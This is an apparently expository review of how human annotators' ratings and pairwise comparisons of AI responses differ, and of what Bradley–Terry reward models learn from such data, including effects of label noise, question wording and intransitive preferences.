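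Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to move people towards either the partial return rule or the regret rule. They displayed the relevant numbers beside each path, trained people to apply a rule, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage partial return, and which path reflected "better decision-making" to encourage regret. The table gives the share of comparisons that matched the intended rule.

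| Intervention | Intended rule | Without the intervention | With the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Numbers on the screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Different question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Different question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

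Showing people the numbers and training them both had clear effects. The new question raised agreement with partial return by about 10 percentage points but did not raise agreement with regret, which people already followed fairly closely. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the new question did not significantly change how well people followed the intended rule.

When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people in the van game and then tested them in a different one, agreement with partial return rose from 60.0% to 86.3%, while agreement with regret stayed at about 73%. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out.

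Training changed people's answers more than their views. Participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned to apply, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret, yet both groups followed their rule in about 75% of comparisons.

The results for wording come from only nine people per question. Each person made up to 50 comparisons, so one or two people with unusual habits could have noticeably affected the result. It is also debatable whether the new wording changed anyone's preference. "Which path do you prefer?" leaves open what should count, and a question about immediate outcomes specifies it, so people who answer the two differently may simply be following the wording.

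The same ambiguity exists when a developer asks which response is "better", though the two rules for the van have no direct counterpart there. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the differences between such rules largely disappear when annotators judge single responses instead of sequences of decisions. Their experiment shows that instructions and wording can affect comparisons, but it had no rating condition, so it doesn't show whether they affect ratings more.

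### When wavering is a weak preference

A defender of current practice can accept much of this and still think the data useful. Most people can tell that a correct answer is better than gibberish without having a settled view of what helpfulness is. Ghafouri and colleagues concede this, and their results for the innocuous questions support it, although those results came from ratings, not pairwise comparisons.

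For closer pairs, a probabilistic model can use an annotator's wavering to estimate the strength of her preference. If she would choose response A on 75% of occasions, the Bradley–Terry model puts A ahead by 1.10, which reflects a modest preference. The result is the same whether she retrieved that preference or constructed it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this approach for constructed preferences that vary because people weigh legitimate considerations differently from day to day. They object that the model can't separate such cases from non-attitudes, or from variation that follows irrelevant features such as wording and order.

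How much non-attitudes distort the recorded preferences depends on how annotators choose when they have no view. Suppose that 60% of annotators have a view about two responses and that 70% of those prefer A. The other 40% have no view, and B is the longer response.

| What annotators without a view do | Share choosing A |
|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 62% |
| Choose whichever response comes first, in random order | 62% |
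| Always choose the longer response | 42% |

A still wins in the first two cases, because people without a view only add random error. But if those people choose by length, B wins, and collecting more comparisons only makes the wrong result look more certain. Asking the same question again wouldn't reveal the problem either, because people who always choose the longer response give the same answer each time.

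Random answers can distort ratings more than comparisons. Suppose every annotator gives response B a score of 80. For response A, 60% of them give a score of 90, and the rest, who have no view of it, give random scores that average 50. A's average is then 74, so B ranks first, although everyone with a view of A scored it higher than B. If the same people compared the two responses and those without a view of A tossed a coin, A would win 80% of the time.

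The defence therefore works best when people's wavering is unrelated to anything the reward model could learn. It fails when the same cue pushes many people the same way, as the money prizes did for the gamblers and the wording did for the reactor requests. It also fails for the reversals between viewing modes, because each mode favours whichever quality is easier to judge in it.

Developers can extend the model to estimate some of these effects, much as they can add a term for position on the screen. They have to know which cue matters and vary it independently of response quality. That is easy for order and harder for length, since a longer response may also be more complete. If two wordings of a question draw attention to different qualities that both matter, the extended model can measure how much the judges' answers differ, but developers still have to decide which wording to use.

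## Experiments that judge the same AI responses both ways

Few researchers have had people both rate and compare the same AI responses. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) did so in *Peering Through Preferences*, using answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot from early 2023. They reported that ratings and comparisons disagreed on roughly 60% of pairs, with ties accounting for most of the disagreement.

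### Ratings and comparisons from different people

The study used 500 pairs of responses to everyday instructions. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk either scored each of the 1,000 responses from 1 to 7 or chose the better response in each pair, with "equal" as a third option. Four people judged every item in each format. Bansal and colleagues combined the answers of three of them, then turned the ratings into preferences by checking which response in each pair scored higher. The table gives the share of pairs with each combination of results.

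| Comparisons | Ratings: equal | Ratings: response 1 | Ratings: response 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.3% | 8.2% | 9.3% | 30.9% |
| Response 1 | 12.4% | 13.1% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| Response 2 | 15.1% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 37.1% |
| Total | 40.8% | 29.1% | 30.0% | |

The two formats disagreed about 59.4% of pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people and 59.4% for the AI annotator, but its tables swap the two figures.) In 45.0% of pairs, one format produced a winner and the other a tie. In 14.2%, ratings favoured one response and comparisons the other. Both formats produced a winner in 41.5% of pairs, and they chose different winners in about a third of those pairs.

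A tie in the ratings is weak evidence that people saw no difference. Workers gave about 80% of responses a score above 4 and often gave a perfect 7, which left little room to separate two good answers. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between annotators, they averaged three scores and rounded to the nearest whole number. If they did the same here, averages of 4.67 and 5.33 would both have become 5.

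Two unrelated sets of answers would also agree sometimes. To find out how often, multiply the share of ties in the ratings by the share of ties in the comparisons, do the same for each response, and add the results:

0.408 × 0.309 + 0.291 × 0.320 + 0.300 × 0.371 = 0.33.

Agreement of 41% is therefore only about 8 points better than chance. The formats look more closely related if ties are left out, since they then agree on 66% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

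Bansal and colleagues also collected judgements from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that was already the cheap option in 2023, on about 42,000 pairs.

| | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 33% | 38% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| Opposite winners, among pairs with a winner in both formats | 34% | 38% |

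The model agreed with itself barely more often than chance. Its ties also meant something different from people's. The instructions for comparing told it to choose one response, and Bansal and colleagues asked twice, with the order swapped, and recorded a tie when its answer changed. In the 47% of comparisons that ended in a tie, the order of the responses therefore decided the answer, whether or not the model would have called them equal. In a smaller test, GPT-4's ratings and comparisons disagreed on 50% of pairs. All of these models are long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence about current AI judges.

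### What might explain the reversals

Thirteen workers gave the ratings and another thirteen made the comparisons, so some of the disagreement must come from differences between people, even after averaging. (Zhao and colleagues mistakenly describe the study as one where the same annotators used both formats.) Drawing a different three of the four workers hardly changed the result, but this shows only that the total disagreement was stable, not how much two groups would disagree if both used the same format.

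Bansal and colleagues checked how well one worker's comparisons matched the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie. The score was 62.7%. By the same rule, the match between ratings and comparisons in the first table is 63.1%, against 56% by chance. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because a group's combined answer should be steadier than one worker's, and the many ties in the ratings produce many half points. Even so, the 59% disagreement between ratings and comparisons looks much less remarkable given how often workers disagree when they all make comparisons.

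The reversals mostly involved close pairs. When one response had the higher rating, it led by an average of 1.58 points if people also preferred it in the comparison, and by 1.28 points if they preferred the other response. The people comparing the responses were also more divided over pairs for which the two formats gave different results. Random error would produce this pattern, since a small mistake can reverse the result for a close pair. A small shift in how much weight people give to each quality would also produce it.

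Bansal and colleagues think people look for different things when they rate responses than when they compare them, and they asked new workers to explain their answers for 50 pairs. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling". Neither response included a blank. The first was short, and the second, a rambling story about sharing an orange, broke several more of the rules. Raters gave the short one 4, 4 and 5. They gave the story 2, 1 and 2, mostly because it broke the rules. But two of the three people who compared the responses preferred the story, and one called the short response "kind of boring in comparison".

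This fits the evaluability hypothesis fairly well. A rater can check a single response against written rules, whereas dullness is easier to notice beside something livelier. But this is one hand-picked example, and the paper's abstract describes the reverse pattern, with raters favouring the denser response and people who compare responses favouring accuracy. Length doesn't seem to explain people's choices in general, since the preferred and rejected responses both averaged about 50 words.

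In a third set of judgements, annotators again scored each response from 1 to 7, and the only change from the separate ratings was that they saw both responses together. The preferences implied by these scores disagreed with those from the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, almost exactly as often as the pairwise choices had.

At first sight this puts the blame on joint evaluation instead of on choosing. But the separate ratings could simply be so noisy that they would disagree with anything, including a second round of separate ratings. Bansal and colleagues don't report such a second round. (Their training experiment, which used the AI annotator's judgements, raises separate questions about what reward models learn from each format.)

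### The same people in both formats

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same people use both formats, which removed one of these problems. They recruited 33 annotators through a graduate computer science course and trained them for an hour. The annotators judged 720 pairs of chatbot responses from a dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. Half the pairs concerned helpfulness and half concerned harmlessness.

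In one task the annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. In the other they chose the better response or neither, and said whether the difference was small or large. They did the two tasks at different times, with the items reshuffled. Two people judged each pair. In the instructions, the researchers asked about "quality" and deliberately left its meaning open.

Dsouza and Kovatchev converted the ratings into preferences and counted agreement in two ways. Two answers are a strict match if they have the same winner or are both ties. They are compatible if they match strictly or if only one of them is a tie. The last column gives weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In this measure, a pair of opposite winners is weighted as a larger disagreement than a tie against a winner.

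| Answers compared | Strict match | Compatible | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, both rating | 54% | 86% | 0.38 |
| Two people, both comparing | 59% | 81% | 0.40 |
| One person, rating and comparing | 60% | 88% | 0.50 |

The same person favored opposite responses in the two formats for only 12% of pairs. Since 20% of the comparisons were ties, between 52% and 72% of all pairs must have had a winner in both formats. The winner therefore reversed in roughly a fifth of those pairs, compared with a third in the earlier study, though the two studies also used different responses, annotators and scales.

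In Dsouza and Kovatchev's full data, people agreed with themselves across formats at least as well as they agreed with someone else in the same format. Dsouza and Kovatchev report weaker agreement between formats than within one, which is part of their reason for concluding that the two tasks may measure different things. But that result appears only after they remove pairs on which the two annotators were at least three points apart. Removing those pairs necessarily raises agreement between annotators, to a kappa of 0.61 for ratings and 0.64 for comparisons. It has much less effect on people's agreement with themselves across formats, which rises to 0.56.

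Dsouza and Kovatchev's other main argument is that the difficulty of judging an item depends more on the task than on the responses. They called an item ambiguous if its two annotators' scores were three or more points apart. About 10% of ratings and 13% of comparisons met this test, but they mostly involved different items. The overlap between the two sets of items was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means identical.

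If the two sets were unrelated, their overlap would be between 0.11 and 0.15, depending on how a pair's two ratings are combined. The observed overlap is low, but about twice what chance would produce. More importantly, a large gap between just two annotators is partly luck, since one of them may have misread the response or been unusually strict. Two new annotators doing the *same* task would also have found a different set of ambiguous items. Without knowing how different, it is hard to say how much the change of format contributed.

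### Asking the same question twice

An annotator who rates A above B and later chooses B over A might also have changed her answer if she had been asked to compare them both times. Experiments can control for this by repeating each question in the same format, with the same person and after about the same delay. If the format makes a real difference, answers should disagree more often between formats than between repeats of the same format.

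The correction is simple if ties are left out. Let *a*_c be the share of repeated comparisons that give the same winner, *a*_r the same share for repeated ratings, and *a*_x the share of pairs where a rating and a comparison agree. Suppose that each format has its own error rate and that errors are independent. If *s* is the share of pairs on which the person's underlying preference differs between the formats, then

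1 − 2*s* = (2*a*_x − 1) / √( (2*a*_c − 1)(2*a*_r − 1) ).

The terms in brackets rescale each agreement rate so that chance agreement is 0 and perfect agreement is 1. The denominator is the agreement that the two formats could reach if their errors were the only source of disagreement.

Suppose that 80% of a person's ratings and comparisons name the same winner, which is close to the result of Dsouza and Kovatchev. The share of preferences that really shifted depends heavily on how repeatable each format is:

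| Same winner on repeat, in either format | Real shift between formats |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% of pairs |
| 95% | 17% |
| 90% | 12.5% |
| 85% | 7% |
| 80% | 0% |

Neither Bansal and colleagues nor Dsouza and Kovatchev report any repeats, so their results could belong in any row. Some later studies supply parts of what is missing.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw two AI responses side by side and said which they would prefer to receive, and by how much. Ten of them returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

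These numbers are low enough to explain many apparent reversals. However, not every failure was a change of sides, since a participant could have moved to "about the same". The study then tested its models on only the "much better" pairs because the slight preferences were so unstable. It did not repeat any ratings.

In their study of Chinese paintings, Zhao and colleagues had each expert rate 10 paintings twice and judge 30 pairs twice. Agreement on the repeated pairs ranged from 78.3% to 93.3% across experts, but the paper gives no matching figure for the ratings. A repeated pair could also appear as few as ten pairs after the original, when an expert might still remember her answer. If repeat agreement in both formats fell within that range, the 80% agreement in the example could reflect a real shift in preference on anywhere from none of the pairs to about 15% of them.

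Studies of other questions have also had people repeat their judgements. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, and later saw some of the pairs again in reversed order. Their answers moved by 0.2 to 0.3 points on average and never by more than one point. Judging similarity is a different task from choosing a favourite, but a study of preferences could use the same design. The repeated slider scores that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed can't be used to estimate how consistent ratings usually are, because those cases were selected for being inconsistent.

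No published study seems to have had the same people judge the same AI responses twice in each format. A good one would randomise which format came first and leave as much time between repeats as between formats. If annotators repeat a comparison after ten minutes but wait a week before rating the same responses, memory makes the comparisons look too reliable and the shift too large. The formula can also exaggerate the shift when different pairs are hard to judge in each format, so researchers would need to estimate error separately for close and clear pairs.

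### An estimate without repeats

Dsouza and Kovatchev's data allow another check, because two people each judged every pair of responses in both formats. If format doesn't matter, one person's ratings should agree with the other person's comparisons about as well as two people agree when they use the same format.

The paper doesn't give that figure, but it can be worked out approximately. The kappas are 0.38 when both people rate, 0.40 when both compare, and 0.50 for each person's own two answers. Dsouza and Kovatchev also report a similar measure of agreement for all four answers together, 0.40. If this is roughly the average of the six matches, then the two that are missing must average

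(6 × 0.40 − 0.38 − 0.40 − 2 × 0.50) / 2 = 0.31.

So two people agree a little less when they use different formats (0.31) than when they use the same one (about 0.39). Independent random error shouldn't cause this drop, because an error in one person's rating lowers agreement equally whichever answer it is compared with. The ratio of the two figures is about 0.8. It would be 1 if both formats recorded the same shared preferences apart from error.

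This suggests a real but modest shift shared by many annotators. The estimate is rough. It could be anywhere from about 0.73 to 0.86 because of rounding in the published figures alone, and sampling error widens that range. People may also call ties on different pairs in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev have released their data, so anyone could calculate the missing agreement figure directly.

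This check would miss shifts that differ from person to person. If comparing makes one annotator care more about tone and another care less, researchers can distinguish these shifts from carelessness only by having annotators repeat their judgements.

### Whether comparisons are more reliable

Researchers often justify pairwise comparison by saying it is more reliable, usually meaning that annotators agree with each other more. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no clear sign of this. Comparisons had more strict matches than ratings, but also more pairs on which two people named opposite winners. The kappas of 0.38 and 0.40 are practically the same, and on the full scales, agreement was slightly higher for ratings, at 0.48 against 0.43 for comparisons.

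The evidence for comparisons is stronger in the study of paintings. Zhao and colleagues converted each expert's ratings into preferences for the same pairs that the experts had compared. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared the paintings and on 28.7% when their preferences were derived from ratings. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among several judges after correcting for chance, was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings.

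The five-point scale probably explains some of this gap, because it forces ties between paintings that an expert could tell apart side by side. The experts also differed in strictness, with average scores ranging from 2.30 to 3.65, even though they had all studied the same reference paintings beforehand. That difference can't explain the gap, because converting scores into preferences keeps only the order of the paintings, and a harsh expert and a generous one can still put two paintings in the same order.

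Practice may explain some of it too. Every expert rated all the paintings first, then compared them after a two-day break, when the paintings were already familiar. The comparisons also took about 108 hours of expert time, while the ratings took 7.

Zhao and colleagues made one attempt to check accuracy rather than agreement. Experts had discussed paintings and sorted them into high, medium and low quality. Rankings based on comparisons put three paintings, one from each group, in the experts' order 92% of the time, compared with 86% for rankings based on ratings. This favours comparisons, but if the experts compared the paintings with one another during their discussion, the standard also came from joint evaluation.

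A study of translation can help show whether agreement improves because judges see two items together or because they choose between them. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, asked professional translators to judge the same machine translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and saying which of two was better. The same three people judged each translation all three ways. The table shows their agreement about which translation was better, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

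| Languages | One translation, errors marked | Two translations, errors marked | Two translations, better one chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Simply choosing between two translations was hardly more reliable than judging one at a time. Marking errors in both translations side by side was the most reliable method. Its advantage was clear for German, although that part of the study had only 104 passages. Seeing the translations together helped when judges still had to examine each one.

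Song and colleagues also looked at errors that appeared in both translations of a passage. Translators who worked on one translation at a time marked the same words in both only 27% of the time for English and 45% for German. When translators saw both side by side, the figures rose to 68% and 79%. Consistency also improved between translations they had never seen together, from 27% to 47% for English and from 46% to 64% for German, perhaps because comparing translations had made them more alert to errors in general.

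*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset from the chip company Nvidia in which annotators saw two AI responses, scored each on several qualities, and then said which was better and by how much. The gap between the two helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference, so scoring and choosing gave similar results when both responses were in view. However, the annotators chose just after scoring and may have wanted to be consistent. Wang and colleagues had also averaged several people's answers and removed the pairs with the most disagreement.

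The comparisons recorded differences that the scores missed. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators showed an overall preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. They couldn't call a tie, so some of these preferences may be slight, but purely random choices would tend to cancel out across annotators.

Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.878 for their final preferences and 0.791 for the helpfulness scores. They calculated the higher figure after discarding outlying answers and dropping pairs without a clear winner, so it doesn't show that comparisons are more reliable. The raw preferences had a kappa of 0.489. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) provides a fairer benchmark for that figure. It converted the helpfulness scores from the same project into preferences and found a kappa of 0.389. Agreement was therefore still higher when people chose between responses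 directly, although the two analyses grouped the answers differently. For a second dataset, in which people also chose directly, *Diverging Preferences* reports a kappa of 0.268. The responses and annotators there were different, so the format may not explain the lower agreement.

Two small studies from 2026 came to opposite results. In one, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated how well ten captions fitted their images, then made two sets of ten comparisons. Any two people agreed on 85% of the preferences implied by their ratings, 95% of comparisons between captions for different images, and 90% of comparisons between two captions for the same image.

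The 95% isn't a fair comparison. According to scores from an earlier dataset, the captions in those pairs were 2.57 points apart on average, so most of the choices were obvious. The average gap across all possible pairs of the ten rated captions is only 1.39 points. The pairs that shared an image were closer still, at 1.16 points, yet people agreed on them more than they did in their ratings. That gives comparisons a small advantage, though judging two captions against one picture may also be easier.

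In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026), people judged paintings for beauty and for how much they liked them. Comparisons took about 11 seconds and ratings about 27, but the correlation between different people's answers was about 30% lower for comparisons. Only five participants remained after the researchers excluded those who gave the same answer every time, and each judged just ten pairs.

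Both of these studies dropped pairs with equal ratings before measuring agreement. That makes ratings look more reliable than they are for close pairs, because it excludes the ratings of people who can't tell two responses apart but keeps forced choices between the same responses, which may be guesses.

Outside AI and art, *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites 2017 work by Carlson and Montgomery in which scores based on people's comparisons of texts were more reliable than experts' direct ratings. It adds that studies of one method often leave out the other, so matched tests are scarce.

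Comparisons often produce somewhat more agreement, but the difference is small in the studies that match people and items most closely. A shared bias, such as a liking for longer answers, could also produce more agreement.

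## What a reward model learns from comparisons

A fitted reward model replaces the annotators and scores far more responses than they could read. Any effect of the comparison format on their judgements can therefore reach the language model, but how it does so depends on the kind of effect. If the format consistently changes how much weight annotators give each quality, the scores reflect the full change. If the judgement of a response depends on the other response in the pair, the scores depend on which pairs the developer collected. Random error mostly narrows the gaps between scores.

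### A steady change of weights

Suppose annotators care about a response's depth and polish. When they see one response at a time, they give depth a weight of 0.2 and polish 0.8. When they see two side by side, they give depth 0.6 and polish 0.4. The evaluability hypothesis predicts this sort of shift toward a quality that is hard to judge in a response seen alone.

| Response | Depth | Polish | Score alone | Score side by side |
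|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 8 | 4 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| S | 4 | 7 | 6.4 | 5.2 |

S is ahead by 1.6 when annotators judge each response alone, but J is ahead by 1.2 when they compare the two. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 1.2 means they choose J about 77% of the time.

A reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features, like the one Liu and colleagues describe, recovers the side-by-side weights from such choices. J has 4 more points of depth than S and 3 fewer of polish, so the 77% shows that

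4*w*_depth − 3*w*_polish = 1.2.

Many weights satisfy this, including 0.3 and 0, but other pairs determine which ones fit. If responses that differ only by one point of depth split the votes about 65 to 35, the weight of depth must be about 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for polish. More comparisons bring the estimates closer to 0.6 and 0.4, never to 0.2 and 0.8. The same logic applies to real reward models, which use thousands of unnamed features.

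Developers usually check a reward model by its held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons withheld from training in which it scores the annotator's choice higher. This check can't reveal the shift, because annotators made the held-out choices with the same side-by-side weights. On pairs like J and S, the fitted model is right 77% of the time, the most any model can achieve given how much annotators vary. A model with the weights people use for single responses would be right only 23% of the time, so it would appear faulty.

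These two sets of weights order about 27% of pairs differently, on the same assumptions about pairs that earlier gave a disagreement in one pair in eight. Training can make the disagreement much larger, because it searches for the responses with the highest reward. If the language model can gain a point of depth only by giving up a point of polish, each such exchange raises the reward by 0.2 and lowers the score that people would give the response alone by 0.6. The possible response with the highest reward is then the one that people would score lowest if they judged each response alone.

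Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. Their argument assumes that, for any two responses, annotators choose the truly better one at least half the time. If the true order is the one people give when they judge each response on its own, the 77% vote for J violates that assumption, and changing the loss function can't fix the problem. If depth deserves the extra weight it gets in comparisons, the comparisons have corrected a mistake and the reward model is better for it. The model would fit the data equally well in both cases, so its fit can't show which is true.

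### When no single set of scores fits

If judgements of a response depend on what it is compared with, they can produce data that no set of scores reproduces. Suppose there are three kinds of response, and A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If the developer collects equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best-fitting scores are equal, because each kind wins half its comparisons.

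Now suppose the developer collects twice as many comparisons of A with B as of the other pairs. At the best fit, each item's predicted number of wins must match its actual number. Out of every four comparisons, A takes part in two against B and one against C, and wins 2 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.7 of them. By symmetry, C's score is 0 and B's is the negative of A's, so A's score *x* has to satisfy

2*L*(2*x*) + *L*(*x*) = 1.7,

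where *L* is the logistic function. The solution is about 0.16. Doubling a different pair gives a different ranking:

| Pair collected twice as often | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| A and B | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0 | A, C, B |
| B and C | 0 | 0.16 | −0.16 | B, A, C |
| C and A | −0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | C, B, A |

Any of the three items can come first, although the annotators' preferences are the same in every row. The fit also predicts winners poorly. In the second row, the scores put A above C and C above B, so they predict the less common winner in two of the three pairings and are right 50% of the time. The ranking A, B, C would be right 60% of the time. A developer would see the poor accuracy in this case, but careless annotators could produce the same figure.

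Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the general result behind this example. The Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over all pairs, of

*p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)),

where *p* is the share of people who really choose the first item and *q* is the share the model predicts. This quantity is zero when the two agree, and each pair's weight is its share of the comparisons. If some set of scores makes every term zero, the weights don't affect the solution, though pairs with more data have less sampling error. Otherwise the fit is a compromise that favours the pairs the developer sampled most.

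With more data, the fitted scores get closer to the best compromise, but the model still doesn't fit the comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues showed this with two sets of artificial comparisons that had the same best-fitting scores, only one of which followed the Bradley–Terry model. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores came close to the best-fitting ones for both sets. The predicted choice shares were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points for the set that didn't follow the model, compared with 2.8 for the set that did.

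The problem arises because there are more pairs than scores. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out that *n* items have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 choice shares, but the model has only *n* − 1 free quantities to describe them. With four responses, the model has to describe six shares with three score gaps. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) adds a cyclic part to the model so that it can represent data that scores alone cannot, and notes that leaving this part out distorts the results most when the data record only wins and losses. But a developer training a language model still needs one number per response.

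Sampling every pair equally often avoids some of the arbitrariness. If each response has its own score, the fitted order then matches the order of average win rates. (Other fitting methods don't guarantee this. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) constructs cases in which a ranking from a Markov-chain version of the model reverses the order of two items' average win rates.) But an item's average win rate depends on its opponents. If a near copy of C is added to the cycle and all four items are compared equally often, B beats two of its three opponents, wins 57% of its contests and comes first, while A drops to 43% and comes last. A language model that writes many C-like responses would have the same effect on its own training data.

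People probably produce few true cycles, so the example exaggerates what sampling does to ordinary data. Milder failures are still likely, and disagreement between people can also cause them. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) simulates a case devised by Ge and colleagues, in which 60% of people like one quality and 40% dislike it. The 60% also value a second quality. One response has 0.01 less of the first quality than another and 0.02 more of the second, so everybody slightly prefers it. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons among six responses gives the first quality too much weight relative to the second, and ranks the unanimously preferred response below the other. With 2,000 comparisons per pair, this happened in all 30 runs.

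The choice of pairs also matters because a reward model can learn only about differences that appear in its data. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on pairs from UltraFeedback. Accuracy was 82.2% for the model trained on UltraFeedback and between 74.0% and 78.4% for the others. The two least accurate models were trained on data that concentrated on safety, and a measure of how well the training pairs covered the test pairs helped explain their lower accuracy. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so these figures measure agreement with that model, not directly with people.

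### Random error and the size of the gaps

Random error at the same rate for every pair shrinks majorities without reversing them, so the reward model fits smaller gaps:

| Share of answers reversed at random | Fitted gap where the true gap is 1.2 | Fitted gap where the true gap is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.20 | 3.00 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 1.83 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 1.22 |
| 30% | 0.44 | 0.76 |

J still scores higher than S in every row, so a developer who generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one would make the same selection, given enough data. The size of the gap matters more in reinforcement learning, because the penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't shrink with it. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to produce J and S, and the penalty has a strength of 0.5. At the optimum, each response's probability is multiplied by e^(score/0.5), up to a common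 factor. A gap of 1.2 makes J 11 times as likely as S, while a gap of 0.67 makes it about four times as likely. The developer could largely offset the smaller gap by weakening the penalty.

Errors do more harm when their rate varies between kinds of pairs. Suppose that accuracy and length each deserve a weight of 1, and that annotators choose wrongly 30% of the time when two responses differ by a point of accuracy but only 5% of the time when they differ by a point of length, because length is easy to see. The fitted weights are then about 0.37 for accuracy and 0.89 for length, so a response with two extra points of accuracy scores lower than one with a single extra point of length. This happens even though no annotator was biased towards length, because the errors were random for each pair but more common when the responses differed in accuracy.

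Actual reward models also don't shrink their gaps as neatly when annotators disagree as the table suggests. *Diverging Preferences* found that they gave similar gaps to pairs that annotators disagreed on and pairs they agreed on, even when the training data included every annotator's label. A network that sees most pairs only once has to estimate the strength of a preference from similar pairs, and apparently it often overestimates that strength.

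### Corrupting the labels on purpose

Wu measured the effect of random error by swapping the winner and loser in part of a training set of 160,800 comparisons of chatbot responses, which Anthropic had released. Wu trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, both far smaller than those developers normally use, and tested them on 8,552 pairs whose labels Wu did not change.

The reward margin is the average score of the winners minus that of the losers. Wu fitted a curve to the results and estimated that the small model's margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were swapped, and the larger model's when 32.6% were. The standard deviations of these estimates across training runs were 0.4 and 3.2 percentage points. The small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. At 50%, where the labels contain no information,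 it fell by 17.4 points, to chance.

Accuracy barely moves because it counts only which response scores higher. Halving every gap would halve the margin but leave accuracy unchanged. Some changes also cancel out. With 10% of labels swapped, the small model reversed its preference on 11.3% of the test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Retraining a model on clean labels might also reverse some close pairs, so the swaps may not have caused all of these changes.

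Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged, which slightly overstates the result. The clean model was only about 17 points better than chance, so losing 4.5 points removes a quarter of that advantage. The effect of random errors on win rates also can't fully explain the larger model's result. Randomly swapping 25% of labels halves a gap of any size, yet the larger model's margin lasted until nearly 33% were swapped. Its margins must have depended partly on how the training went, as well as on how often each kind of response won.

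The original labels already contained errors. The dataset's creators agreed with only about 63% of the annotators' choices when they checked them. Wu takes this to mean that 10% to 15% of the labels were wrong. If creators and annotators made independent errors at the same rate, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of nearly 25%, although some of the disagreement was presumably about taste.

In a second experiment, Wu swapped 30% of the labels, chosen by margin. Swapping the labels on the pairs with the smallest margins removed nearly all the signal, and the small model reversed its preference on 40% of test pairs. Swapping those with the largest margins reversed only 23%. This is surprising, because the Bradley–Terry loss responds most strongly to a label that contradicts a clear difference. If the result holds up, it matters for format effects, which also reverse close pairs more than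 clear ones. But a format effect that changes the weights would reverse only the close pairs in which the two qualities conflict.

As the labels got worse, the reward model's scores followed response length more closely. The correlation between score and length was 0.16 for the model trained on unswapped labels and 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped. With 50% swapped, the rank correlation reached 0.39 although nothing in those labels favoured longer responses, so a reward model with little to learn from doesn't necessarily give random scores.

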